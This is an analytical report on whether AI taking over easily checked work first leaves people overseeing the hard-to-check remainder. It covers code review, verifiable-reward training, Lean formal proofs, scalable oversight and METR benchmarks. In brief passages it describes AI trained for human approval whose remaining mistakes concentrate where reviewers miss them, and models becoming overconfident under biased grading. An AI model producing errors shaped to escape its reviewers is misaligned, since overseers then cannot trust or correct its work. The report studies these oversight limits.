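# What is left for people to oversee when AI takes over the work that is easiest to check

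## The claim and the terms it uses

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what AI systems produce and do, and correct or stop them when they go wrong. Laws, company rules and plans for AI safety all depend on it. If AI advances fastest where results are easy to check, as with a program that either passes its tests or fails them, people would be left to do or supervise the work in which mistakes show up late or never. One worry is that they may be poor judges of that work.

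In code review, for example, a second programmer reads a change before it enters a software product. Google's guide, *What to look for in a code review*, lists style, naming, comments, tests and complexity as things to check, and puts overall design first. Software can now handle much of that list. Fung (2026), in *Running an AI-native engineering org*, describes a team at the AI company Anthropic on which people used to review everything. Now the company's AI model, Claude, handles style, catches bugs and adds tests, and people review where their expertise matters, such as a lawyer on legal risk or a specialist on security-sensitive code.

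Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, asked developers at a large multinational software company about the same change. Of the 322 who rated the statement, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. One developer described an AI-written code change that fixed the problem at hand but introduced a bug in the way people nearly always view their mail. The team noticed the bug only after the code was merged.

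Even when tests run automatically, a reviewer still has to judge whether the design was wise, and it may take years to find out. A bad design makes later changes slow and expensive, but those problems have many other possible causes, so the design may never be identified as the source.

### Doing, checking and finding out

In *Execution and Evaluation*, the economist Gan (2026) separates two functions that most jobs mix. Doing, which Gan calls "execution", produces a first version of something, such as code, a report or an estimate. Checking, which Gan calls "evaluation", determines whether that version is correct and fit for use. This distinction differs from the one between routine and non-routine work, since an inspector's checks can be entirely routine.

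The burden of checking is the time, skill, delay and risk involved in finding out whether a result is right. It can be much larger or smaller than the burden of producing the result. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to verify. Anyone can propose a new diet in one line, but finding out whether it helps takes years. In this report, checkable work means work whose result competent judges can quickly and easily agree is right or wrong.

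In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute use related terms. They call a task crisp when it has clear criteria of success on which experts agree, and fuzzy when it lacks them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as recognizing a bus in a photograph, which people can do without being able to define a bus. Hard-to-supervise tasks are fuzzy tasks on which human judgment of the result is systematically flawed. A crisp task is not always easy to check, since a long mathematical proof is crisp but may take a referee months to verify.

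Easy checks matter for training because in reinforcement learning an AI system makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones. The score is called a verifiable reward if a program computes it, by running tests or comparing an answer with a key, but not if it is a person's rating of an essay. Even an automatic score depends on someone having decided what to test, which is why Google's guide says that "a human must ensure that tests are valid".

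Feedback is information that someone receives after making a judgment and that shows whether the judgment was correct. A colleague's agreement or a manager's approval does not count. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgments that prove correct. A reviewer who is "90% sure" about each of a hundred changes is well calibrated if about ninety of those judgments are correct, and overconfident if only about seventy are. Without feedback, nobody can measure the reviewer's calibration, including the reviewer.

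Oversight means judging an AI system's output or conduct with the power to reject or correct it. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), oversight is effective if it "reduces occurrence and severity of harms". *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for an overseer, drawn from earlier work: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a risk, control over one's own conduct (which a fatigued overseer lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. The argument below is mostly about knowledge. The European Union's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to give oversight to competent people, but Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that it does not specify how to maintain that competence once AI performs the routine work.

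"Judgment" is also ambiguous. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, note that writers conflate two meanings of the word, setting goals and being able to tell whether an output is good. Questions of accuracy and calibration belong to the second. A design review usually involves both, so a dispute over whether a design was "wise" may actually be about what the product was for.

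### The argument in five premises

1. AI takes over checkable work first.
2. The remaining work, which people still do or oversee, is therefore richer in what is hard to check.
3. People judge less accurately where feedback is poor, and they also know less well how accurate they are.
4. Losing the checkable work takes away practice and track records as well.
5. Proposals for overseeing AI systems stronger than their overseers rest, somewhere, on sound human judgments.

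The conclusion is that oversight weakens as more comes to depend on it. Parts of this argument are old. Lisanne Bainbridge made a version of the point about practice in a 1983 paper on industrial automation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) give their own version in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer".

Premise 1 could be true because of how AI is trained or because of what people choose to delegate. Verifiable rewards let developers score enormous numbers of attempts with little effort, and Wei's "verifier's law" predicts that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. People also hand over what they can check. Engineers whom Anthropic (2025) interviewed about their own use of Claude tended to delegate tasks that they could "relatively easily sniff-check on correctness". Either reason can apply without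 the other. For example, a system might be excellent at design while engineers keep design for themselves because they cannot tell whether its designs are good. The premise would be false if both AI improved just as quickly on work that nobody can check, perhaps because skill learned from tests and answer keys carries over, and organizations delegated work regardless of how well they could check it. It would be true but unimportant if hard-to-check work followed only six months later, because the effects described in the rest of the argument would have little time to develop.

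To illustrate premise 2, suppose a job takes 100 hours, 60 of them checkable. If AI completely takes over 45 of the checkable hours and 5 of the others, 50 hours remain, 35 of them hard to check. The hard-to-check share has risen from 40% to 70%, although the number of hard-to-check hours has fallen from 40 to 35. This result assumes that nothing else about the job changes. New checkable tasks could fill the freed hours, someone could invent an easy test for work that used to require judgment, or AI could take over the hard-to-check work at the same rate. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents, AI systems that write and change software on their own, can replace human inspection of code, and that design documents and dedicated architecture reviews are better ways to oversee design than reading individual changes. If that is right, the hard judgment moves out of code review,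 but people still exercise it until agents run the architecture reviews too.

Premise 3 contains two claims, one about accuracy and one about calibration, and either could fail alone. Work that is hard to check may also be harder to do, so a fair test compares people who learn how their judgments turned out with people who do not, on questions of equal difficulty. The premise would be false if the two groups were equally accurate and their confidence matched their accuracy equally well. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which is about university mathematics, gives a reason to expect a difference. Without a bounded check, meaning a procedure that settles the matter with limited effort, verifying an answer takes the full competence needed to produce it. People also judge their own comprehension badly, and the least competent judge it worst, so those who most need to recheck an answer are the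 least likely to know it.

Under premise 4, people lose both skill and information about who has it. According to Gan, junior workers develop much of the ability to evaluate work by doing it, running into errors and learning what a correct result requires. Checkable work also leaves a record of who was right, which an organization can use to decide whose opinion to trust on harder questions. Loss of skill should lower unaided detection, the share of errors that a person finds without the usual automated help. Gan and Gan treat future checking ability as a stock made up of whatever survives from today and any new practice and training that have become effective. In their framework, simulations and designed exercises may replace routine production. The premise would fail if such substitutes fully restored both the skill and the record.

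The argument would also fail if checkable work had never taught anyone to judge uncheckable work. That puts premise 4 in some tension with premise 3. The more skill carries over from checkable to uncheckable work, the more people lose when the checkable work goes, but the less they would have suffered from poor feedback while they still had it. The argument is strongest if some of the skill carries over, but not all of it.

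Premise 5 concerns scalable oversight, a set of methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge reliably unaided. One method splits a large question into pieces small enough for a person to judge. In another, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Bowkis and colleagues say that current protocols assume a single person can judge each piece clearly and correctly, but that some pieces will themselves be fuzzy. A method that ran entirely on mechanical checks, or one that tolerated unreliable judges because their errors cancelled out, would refute the premise. Bowkis and colleagues also allow that splitting a task helps even when some judgments are wrong, provided people judge the pieces more correctly than the whole.

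The conclusion depends on some of the five premises more than others. Without premise 5, workplaces would still have a problem, but plans for controlling much stronger AI could work without these human judgments. Without premise 4, people would judge the remaining work poorly, but their judgment would not get worse over time. If premise 1 is false, the mix of work might not shift at all. "Oversight weakens" refers to the human judgments. Products could still improve overall, because machines may remove so many checkable mistakes that total errors fall. The conclusion matters most where the serious mistakes are hard to check.

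The volume of output can also exceed what people are able to check, even if each item is no harder to judge. In Gan's model, V is people's checking capacity, L is the load of work that needs human checking, and m is the share of all checking that machines can do. When V is less than L, the share of output that gets checked is m + (1 − m) × V/L. If m is 0.2 and people can check half the human load, 60% of output gets checked. If output then doubles, that share falls to 40%. Mechanical checks, where they exist, solve this problem completely, because when m is 1 everything gets checked however much is produced. Catalini, Hui and Wu build an economic model around the same scarcity of verification.

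### Selection of tasks, of cases and of errors

"What is left for people" can mean what remains after any one of three filters, and evidence about one is easy to mistake for evidence about another.

Task selection determines which kinds of work go to machines. In code review, for example, machines handle formatting and testing, and people still handle design. Premises 1 and 2 are about this selection.

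Selection of cases happens within a single task. A machine settles some cases and passes the rest to a person, which is known as triage. For software agents, *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends that people review only changes that are contested, cross a boundary of authority or pose consequential risk. The person still has the same job but sees a different sample of cases. A reviewer who is right about 99% of easy changes and 70% of hard ones would be about 96% accurate on a stream of 90 easy and 10 hard changes. If a machine took the easy ones, the reviewer's accuracy would fall to 70% with no loss of skill. A less visible problem is that if the machine passes on only the cases where it has low confidence, nobody checks the ones where it is confident and wrong.

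Selection of errors concerns the mistakes that get past review. A check removes the faults it can detect, so a person who reads only code that has passed its tests sees only the faults that the tests missed. Training can have a similar effect. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers train AI for human approval, its remaining mistakes concentrate among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen even when a person still reviews every case of every task. Sending reviewers a random sample of the easy changes would undo the selection of cases but not the selection of errors.

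### Work people do and work they only oversee

The remaining work includes doing, where people produce something themselves, and overseeing, where they supervise what machines produce. The engineers at Anthropic mostly kept high-level design for themselves, which is doing. A security specialist who reads AI-written code on Fung's team is overseeing. Someone who has made a design knows which alternatives they rejected and why, while an overseer sees only the finished work and has to reconstruct any reasons behind it. Many people now do both at once. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the user of an AI agent pursues their own goal with it while also approving its actions and watching for harm.

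The premises affect doing hard-to-check work and overseeing it differently. Poor feedback affects both, but a person who still does the work gets practice in it, whereas one who only approves it may get very little. Mistakes shaped by training for human approval appear in the AI's work, so they are mainly a problem for the overseer. A given piece of work also doesn't stay in one category. The engineers at Anthropic described the limit of what they delegate as a "moving target". An engineer may design a system this year, approve an agent's designs the next, and after that see only the designs the agent flags.

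## What makes work cheap or costly to check

Before handing a task to an AI system, an engineer needs to know what it would take to find out that the result was wrong. That depends partly on whether competent judges agree on what a good result looks like. It also depends on the speed of the check, which can take seconds or weeks, and on the expert time, equipment or computing power it requires. Checks can also be noisy, meaning that they sometimes give the wrong answer, as when a blood test gives a false alarm. Finally, even a quick check may involve a delay before it can be done at all. Checking a forecast of next winter's temperatures means waiting until winter, though reading the thermometer takes only a moment.

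Trying something and seeing what happens is often the easiest way to check it, but only if failure does little harm. A program can crash on a test machine a hundred times without hurting anyone. At the other extreme, Bowkis and colleagues describe a safety assessment that wrongly clears a dangerous AI system. Developers might discover the mistake only after they had put the system to use.

AI researchers have drawn up similar lists to explain which tasks are easy to train AI on. Wei names five properties:

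- Objective truth: "everyone agrees what good solutions are". A crossword has this property and a poem does not.
- Fast to verify: "any given solution can be verified in a few seconds". A medical trial fails badly here.
- Scalable to verify: "many solutions can be verified simultaneously". A thousand computers can run tests side by side, but a single telescope has to make its observations in turn.
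- Low noise: "verification is as tightly correlated to the solution quality as possible". An answer key does better than a tired examiner.
- Continuous reward, by which Wei means that "it's easy to rank the goodness of many solutions for a single problem". Most standard tests of AI lack this property, because an answer is simply right or wrong, but averaging over many questions produces a graded score.

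According to the AI researcher Karpathy (2025), in *Verifiability*, how far an AI system can practice a task depends on three conditions. The task has to be "resettable", so that the system can begin again after each try. It also has to be "efficient", so that the system can try many times, and "rewardable", meaning that a program can score every try.

Both lists are stricter than an overseer needs, because an overseer only needs a trustworthy verdict on the case at hand, not a thousand attempts or a ranking. A surgeon can see within a minute that a stitch has stopped a bleed, although no program computes a score and nobody can reset the patient. But neither list mentions harm. Karpathy's "resettable" comes closest, since nobody can start over after an attempt that does lasting damage.

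### Difficulty, routine and ease of description

Five tasks differ widely on these properties:

| Task | Agreed criteria | Effort of one check | Noise | Delay | Safe to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a sudoku | Yes | Moments | None | None | Yes |
| Adding two 900-digit numbers | Yes | As much as doing the sum | Slips, if done by hand | None | Yes |
| Claiming that a diet is healthy | Partly | A large trial | High | Years | Not always |
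| Spotting a bus in a photograph | Yes, in clear cases | A glance | Low | None | Yes |
| Judging a research agenda | No | Long study by experts | High | Years or decades | Depends on the field |

The diet gets a "partly" because people can disagree about which outcomes count, such as weight, energy or heart disease. Its noise is high because participants stray from the diet and because many other habits affect their health.

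Work that is hard to do can be very easy to check. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but confirming them takes a split second. By contrast, a patient child could add 900-digit numbers, yet Wei points out that checking the sum often takes as much work as doing it.

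A computer can check a sum instantly by adding the numbers again, even though this takes as much work as adding them the first time. The difficulty of checking can therefore mean either the absolute effort or the effort compared with doing the work. Work is checkable when the absolute effort of checking it is small. Much of the disagreement about whether people can supervise AI comes from confusing these two measures.

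Work can be routine and still be hard to check. A doctor may give the same dietary advice ten times a day without learning whether it helped. A proof of a new theorem is far from routine, but software can check it if someone writes it in a form that software can read.

How easy a task is to describe is separate from how easy it is to check. According to Karpathy, the best way to predict in the 1980s which jobs computers would affect was to ask whether someone could spell out the procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping, because programmers had to write every step by hand. Developers now specify an objective and let training find a program that meets it, so whether they can verify the result matters more. Spotting a bus is easy to verify but hard to reduce to rules. Wei's diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", is a complete procedure in five words but very slow to verify.

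### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Bowkis and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, terms they take from Leike's *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment are near the crisp end. Identifying objects in images and deciding what a research paper implies are fuzzy. Among fuzzy tasks, people judge ordinary writing well enough that developers can train AI on their ratings. People are much worse at steering a body of research, such as deciding which directions are worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole is broad enough. Bowkis and colleagues class steering research as hard to supervise.

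The systematic flaws in judgment that define this class are worse than random error. Averaging ten reviewers' scores removes much of the error if their mistakes are independent, but if all ten admire the same fashionable idea, averaging leaves the error in place and makes the group look more certain. Bowkis and colleagues cite 19th-century physicists, who widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. The belief ended only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because its hypotheses are easy to test. Bowkis and colleagues say such correction works less well in fields like psychology, where researchers can rarely confirm a hypothesis with much confidence.

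How hard a task is to supervise also depends on who supervises it. Some tasks are easy for a specialist to judge but hard for anyone else, so a company could make the same work easier or harder to supervise by changing its reviewers.

Tasks that look easy to check often include parts that require judgment. In automated red teaming, an AI system probes another system for bad behavior, and a program could count how often it finds some. Bowkis and colleagues point out that someone still has to choose which behaviors to look for, build the test environment, interpret what the target did and decide how to present the results. A count of successful attacks doesn't show whether those choices were good.

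### Formal proof and the meaning of a theorem

Mathematics has the most powerful mechanical check of any field, which makes it a good place to see what such a check leaves to people. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked at every step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. According to its creator (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*), Lean relies on a small trusted core, called the kernel, and other programs can check its proofs independently.

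A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, and Lean's kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the ones before. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as a remedy for a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally check every result. Readers don't need to recheck the steps of a proof that the kernel has accepted.

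People still need to read the theorem's statement, even when Lean checks the proof. Xena, a mathematicians' project, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses its built-in type for counting numbers, which includes zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

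If a formal statement is accidentally false, people will find the mistake when they can't prove it, but a statement that is true and weaker than intended can still be proved. Suppose someone formalizes a theorem about all even numbers and accidentally restricts it to those below 100. Lean would accept a correct proof of the restricted theorem, and only a reader who knew what the theorem was supposed to say would notice the problem.

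A paper can come with working Lean code that does not check its main theorem. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% came with Lean code. Xena counted 290 theorems with code and found that for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. Someone who knew only that the paper came with working code could easily think that Lean had checked the whole result.

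OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after the release because a sign error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code, and Lean would not have accepted a proof with a broken step. But all three withdrawals came from a single mistake, so they are very weak evidence of how much more reliable the formalized papers are.

The mechanical part of the check now takes far less human labor. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years of human labor. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines. Running such a check can still require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked a mathematician at Xena to look at the code, their own computer ran out of memory,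 and Anthropic had to lend them a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

How much a person has to read depends on the definitions behind the theorem. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has over 100,000 definitions that human experts have checked carefully, so a theorem that uses only those may take two lines to state. The Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of new definitions at the time of Xena's post. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of journal pages. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues present a formal version of 43.1 million lines. By Xena's estimate, about 5,600 of those lines, or roughly one in 7,700, contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning.

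That saves an enormous amount of work, but someone still has to read those lines, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the theorem. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof goes through. This is good evidence when the theorem gives a complete list, because a wrongly defined entry would probably leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. It would be much weaker evidence for a theorem that could easily stay true with a faulty definition. During the mechanical check, Cureton and colleagues also found an issue in a published argument for one of the intermediate theorems and had to take a different route.

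### Is checking easier than doing?

If checking is generally easier than doing, people could supervise AI systems whose work they could never produce themselves. Leike (2022), who was then working at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that checking is easier than doing in a wide range of fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. Employers spend far less time evaluating staff than the staff spend working, and if those evaluations were worthless, promotions and firings would be random.

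Leike's most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Even so, review committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and agreed 94% of the time on accepting papers rated highly enough for a talk or spotlight. The 77% is better than chance, but two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would still agree 62.5% of the time, mostly on rejections. Agreement also shows only that the committees shared a standard. Leike limits the conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS and leaves open whether the papers advance science.

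Leike also appeals to the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. It implies that for many problems a computer can check a solution quickly but cannot find one quickly. However, NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, so the conjecture doesn't show how common quickly checkable problems are. Outside that class, doing the work can be easier than checking it. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. A reviewer can get around this by accepting only programs that are simple or come with a proof. This works as long as reviewers can tell when they don't understand a program, but it is dangerous when they wrongly believe they do.

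Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, uses shopping as evidence for the opposite view. Wentworth expects that in-depth research into a random household object would usually reveal flaws that the buyer would gladly have paid to avoid. The buyer never notices them, so the manufacturer has no reason to fix them. Wentworth is relying on an impression, not a survey, and accepts that testing it would be costly. One reader, however, reported that learning more about popular products mostly reveals good ideas behind them.

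Wentworth's other examples are harder to dismiss. Suppose 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that can be launched only once, and a single bad part ruins it. If the launch fails, the worker who made one connector still doesn't know whether that connector was at fault, because the failure gives almost no information about any one worker's part.

One reply to Wentworth's essay is that it attacks the wrong claim, because Leike's side says only that checking is easier than doing, which can be true even when checking is hard. A refrigerator may be hard to evaluate but even harder to build, so buying one makes sense even if it has hidden flaws. The same reasoning supports delegating much ordinary work to AI. It is less help to someone deciding whether to approve an AI system that could do serious harm, because that person needs a reliable check however hard the system was to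 build. Wentworth argues that one hard-to-verify property is enough to block delegation if the system needs that property to be safe. The logic is sound, but it doesn't establish how many such properties there are.

*Ascertaining Learning* divides the cases more precisely, by whether a bounded check exists. Even a student who could never have found an eigenvector of a matrix *A*, a vector that *A* only stretches or shrinks, can test whether a vector *v* is one by multiplying the two and seeing whether the result is a multiple of *v*. No such procedure can settle whether an exponential or a logistic curve is the right model of a growing population. The two curves look almost the same at first, and choosing between them requires knowing what might eventually limit the growth. The paper therefore claims that verifying such work takes full competence, and sometimes more, since people can avoid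 a plausible mistake more easily than they can spot one. It cites research in which undergraduates judging supposed proofs could be inaccurate and relied on surface features such as format and symbols.

"Full competence" seems too strong a requirement as a general rule. Buyers can judge a smartphone without engineering skill because they experience many of its qualities directly. Leike's counterexample is nutritional supplements, which are often ineffective or contaminated because buyers can't tell without a laboratory. So full competence seems necessary mainly when no bounded check exists and the consequences don't reach the judge in a recognizable form. Both are usually true of a research agenda.

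Confirming a flaw is also usually easier than ruling out flaws. If someone reports a security hole in a program and shows how to exploit it, a reviewer can try the attack. To establish that there are no holes, the reviewer has to consider everything an attacker might do. Cook makes the same point about mathematics, where one example proves that a solution exists, but someone who claims that none exists may not have looked hard enough. Leike allows that checking may not be easier than doing the work when an author is deliberately hiding something. If a reviewer suspects that code is malicious and can't safely run it, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

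### Turning costly checks into cheap ones

People can often make work easier to check by preparing something in advance, and Wei gives answer keys and tests as examples. Checking a solution to a competition math problem is trivial with an answer key. Reading a stranger's code is tedious, but a good set of test cases makes it quick to check any number of programs. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. A list of famous Dutch soccer players would speed up the grading of "name a Dutch soccer player", but someone would still have to look up a correct answer that was not on the list.

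Whether a check is worth preparing depends on how often people will use it. If a test suite takes 40 hours to write and saves one hour of reading per program, it has saved as much time as it took after 40 programs. An AI system in training may make millions of attempts, so even a check that takes a great deal of work to build can be worthwhile. A company deciding once whether to enter a new market would probably spend more effort building a check than the check would save.

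The producer can also make a result easier to check by supplying evidence with it. Some methods of proving that a large number is prime also produce a certificate, a short piece of data that lets anyone confirm the result quickly. Cook notes that certain optimization problems have similar certificates, so a powerful computer might find the best solution and a phone could verify it. Formal proofs work the same way, since most of the effort goes into writing them and the kernel does the checking. Writing them used to require specialists, but *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) now gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to formally verify their own papers.

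Software can gain even more from formal proof, because tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. De Moura reports that a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a compression library, into Lean. The translation passed the library's tests, and the AI then proved the code correct for every possible input. "Correct" here means that the code meets its formal specification, which might require that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original, without setting any requirement for speed. Wentworth objects that writing down exactly what a customer wants in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code. AI can now do much of that writing, but the customer still has to read the specification and check that it describes what they wanted.

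Good timing can also make work easier to check. *Benchmarking Real Work* (2026) proposes saving a copy of a software project before an engineer starts a task, and giving AI agents the same task later. Because the engineer has just done the work, grading the agents' attempts takes much less effort than it would for someone new to the task. This advantage depends on the grader having done the whole task first, which fits the argument that checks of this sort require the competence to do the work.

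When people can't prepare an answer key, a test or a proof, they often measure something else that shows up sooner. A diet study can measure cholesterol after a few weeks instead of waiting years to count heart attacks. This shortens the delay but adds noise, because cholesterol predicts heart disease imperfectly. Research funders similarly count papers and citations, and Leike acknowledges that researchers have learned to chase those numbers.

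## Does AI take over checkable work first?

The way developers train AI and the way people choose what to delegate both give reason to expect AI to take over checkable work first. Most of the evidence about how big a gap this creates between checkable and other work, and how long the gap lasts, appeared in 2026.

### Training with verifiable rewards

Training with verifiable rewards starts from a large set of tasks, each paired with a program that scores answers. It then repeats four steps:

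1. The model attempts a task several times. The attempts differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
2. The program scores every attempt, for example 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails.
3. An update slightly changes the model's internal numbers, so that it becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts.
4. The updated model attempts the next tasks.

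In one common version, the size of the update depends on how far each score is above or below the average for that task. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt counts for +0.75 and each failing one for −0.25. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing, so the method works only on tasks the model can already solve some of the time.

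This loop is fast when checks are quick. If a check takes one minute, a thousand computers can score a million attempts in about 17 hours. But if a check takes a year, as with a diet, the first update can't happen until the year is over.

Random scoring errors also slow learning. Suppose the program gives the wrong score one time in five. Good attempts then average 0.8 and bad ones 0.2, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.6, and the model needs roughly three times as many attempts to learn the same amount. More attempts don't remove systematic errors. If graders prefer reports that sound confident, every round of training makes the model sound more confident, however good the work is.

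An easy check is useful even without training a model on it. Wei gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many candidate solutions, scores them automatically and builds on the best. It works well on problems like finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1, where a computer can measure every candidate.

### The verifier's law as a prediction

Wei's "verifier's law" predicts that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it will be to train AI to do it. It also predicts that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify, and Wei expects problems with all five of the properties listed earlier to be solved "in the next few years". The first prediction is hard to test exactly because nobody has a scale of verifiability. A more testable version is that, among tasks people find equally hard, AI improves faster on those that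 are easier to check.

Wei supports the law by pointing out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would have trouble becoming popular. If researchers rarely build benchmarks for hard-to-check work, a long list of solved benchmarks doesn't show that AI is slower at such work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, similarly objects that tests scored mechanically as pass or fail favor clear-cut tasks over messy ones.

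Changes in the speed of progress provide better evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers had targeted those areas, and a program can easily verify the answers. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which tests models on writing code for unusual machine-learning problems without external tools. A program can score that test too, but recent training had not focused on that setup. The comparison is weak because Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for WeirdML V2, but it suggests that an available check matters mainly when developers use it for training.

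Some work is easy to check but still difficult to train on. Anyone can see whether a robot has cleared a table, yet robots' success rate on real household tasks was 12% in the 2026 AI Index, which Margondai and colleagues cite. Each attempt takes minutes and can break things, and someone has to tidy up afterward. So premise 1 is too broad. Training favors work that is easy to attempt many times as well as easy to check, and people may keep a good deal of checkable physical work for some time.

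### Why buyers start with work they can check

Suppose a task takes a person T hours, and an AI system does it correctly with probability p at almost no cost. If a person can check the result in c hours and redoes the task whenever the AI fails, the expected human time is c + (1 − p)T, which is less than T whenever p is greater than c/T. For a five-hour task with a half-hour check, delegation saves time on average if the AI succeeds more than 10% of the time.

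If nobody can check the result, failures aren't caught before they do damage. Let D be the damage from one failure, measured in hours of work. Delegation is then worthwhile only if (1 − p)D is less than T, so p must be greater than 1 − T/D. If D is 50 times T, the AI has to succeed more than 98% of the time. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives the same figure, writing that some "reliability-critical and poorly verifiable" tasks need success rates of at least 98% to be worth automating. A sensible buyer might therefore use an AI system that succeeds 90% of the time for work that can be checked, but not for work that can't.

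OpenAI's researchers seem to delegate in roughly this way. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. According to *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, a Chinese-language article on the announcement by 龙玥 (Long Yue), agents' output grew in all six categories of research work between January and August 2026, with the largest increases in writing code, technical help and review, and running experiments. Decisions about what to work on, or whether to continue, made up only a small share of the output. That share somewhat understates the agents' role in decisions, because output is measured by the amount of text, and a decision takes far less text than a program.

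Companies are also quickly delegating more work to AI. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The exact share is uncertain because the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, but even half that share would be a large change in six months.

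### Longer tasks and the limits of measurement

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon on METR's tasks, most of them in software, is doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

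Capabilities are getting harder to measure, partly because models have nearly exhausted the older tests. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Longer tests are expensive to build because timing two experts on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled labor. The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

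These results show very fast progress on checkable work, but testing premise 1 requires comparing them with results on work that is harder to check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents' measured performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work holistically instead of by algorithm. For example, a program might pass all its tests and still be unfit to merge. Agents also did worse on messier tasks, and METR describes its own tasks as "cleaner" than real economically valuable labor.

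METR's latest round of tests included some that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But models have improved a great deal at designing evaluations. METR rated the newest ones "borderline above the bar" at this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

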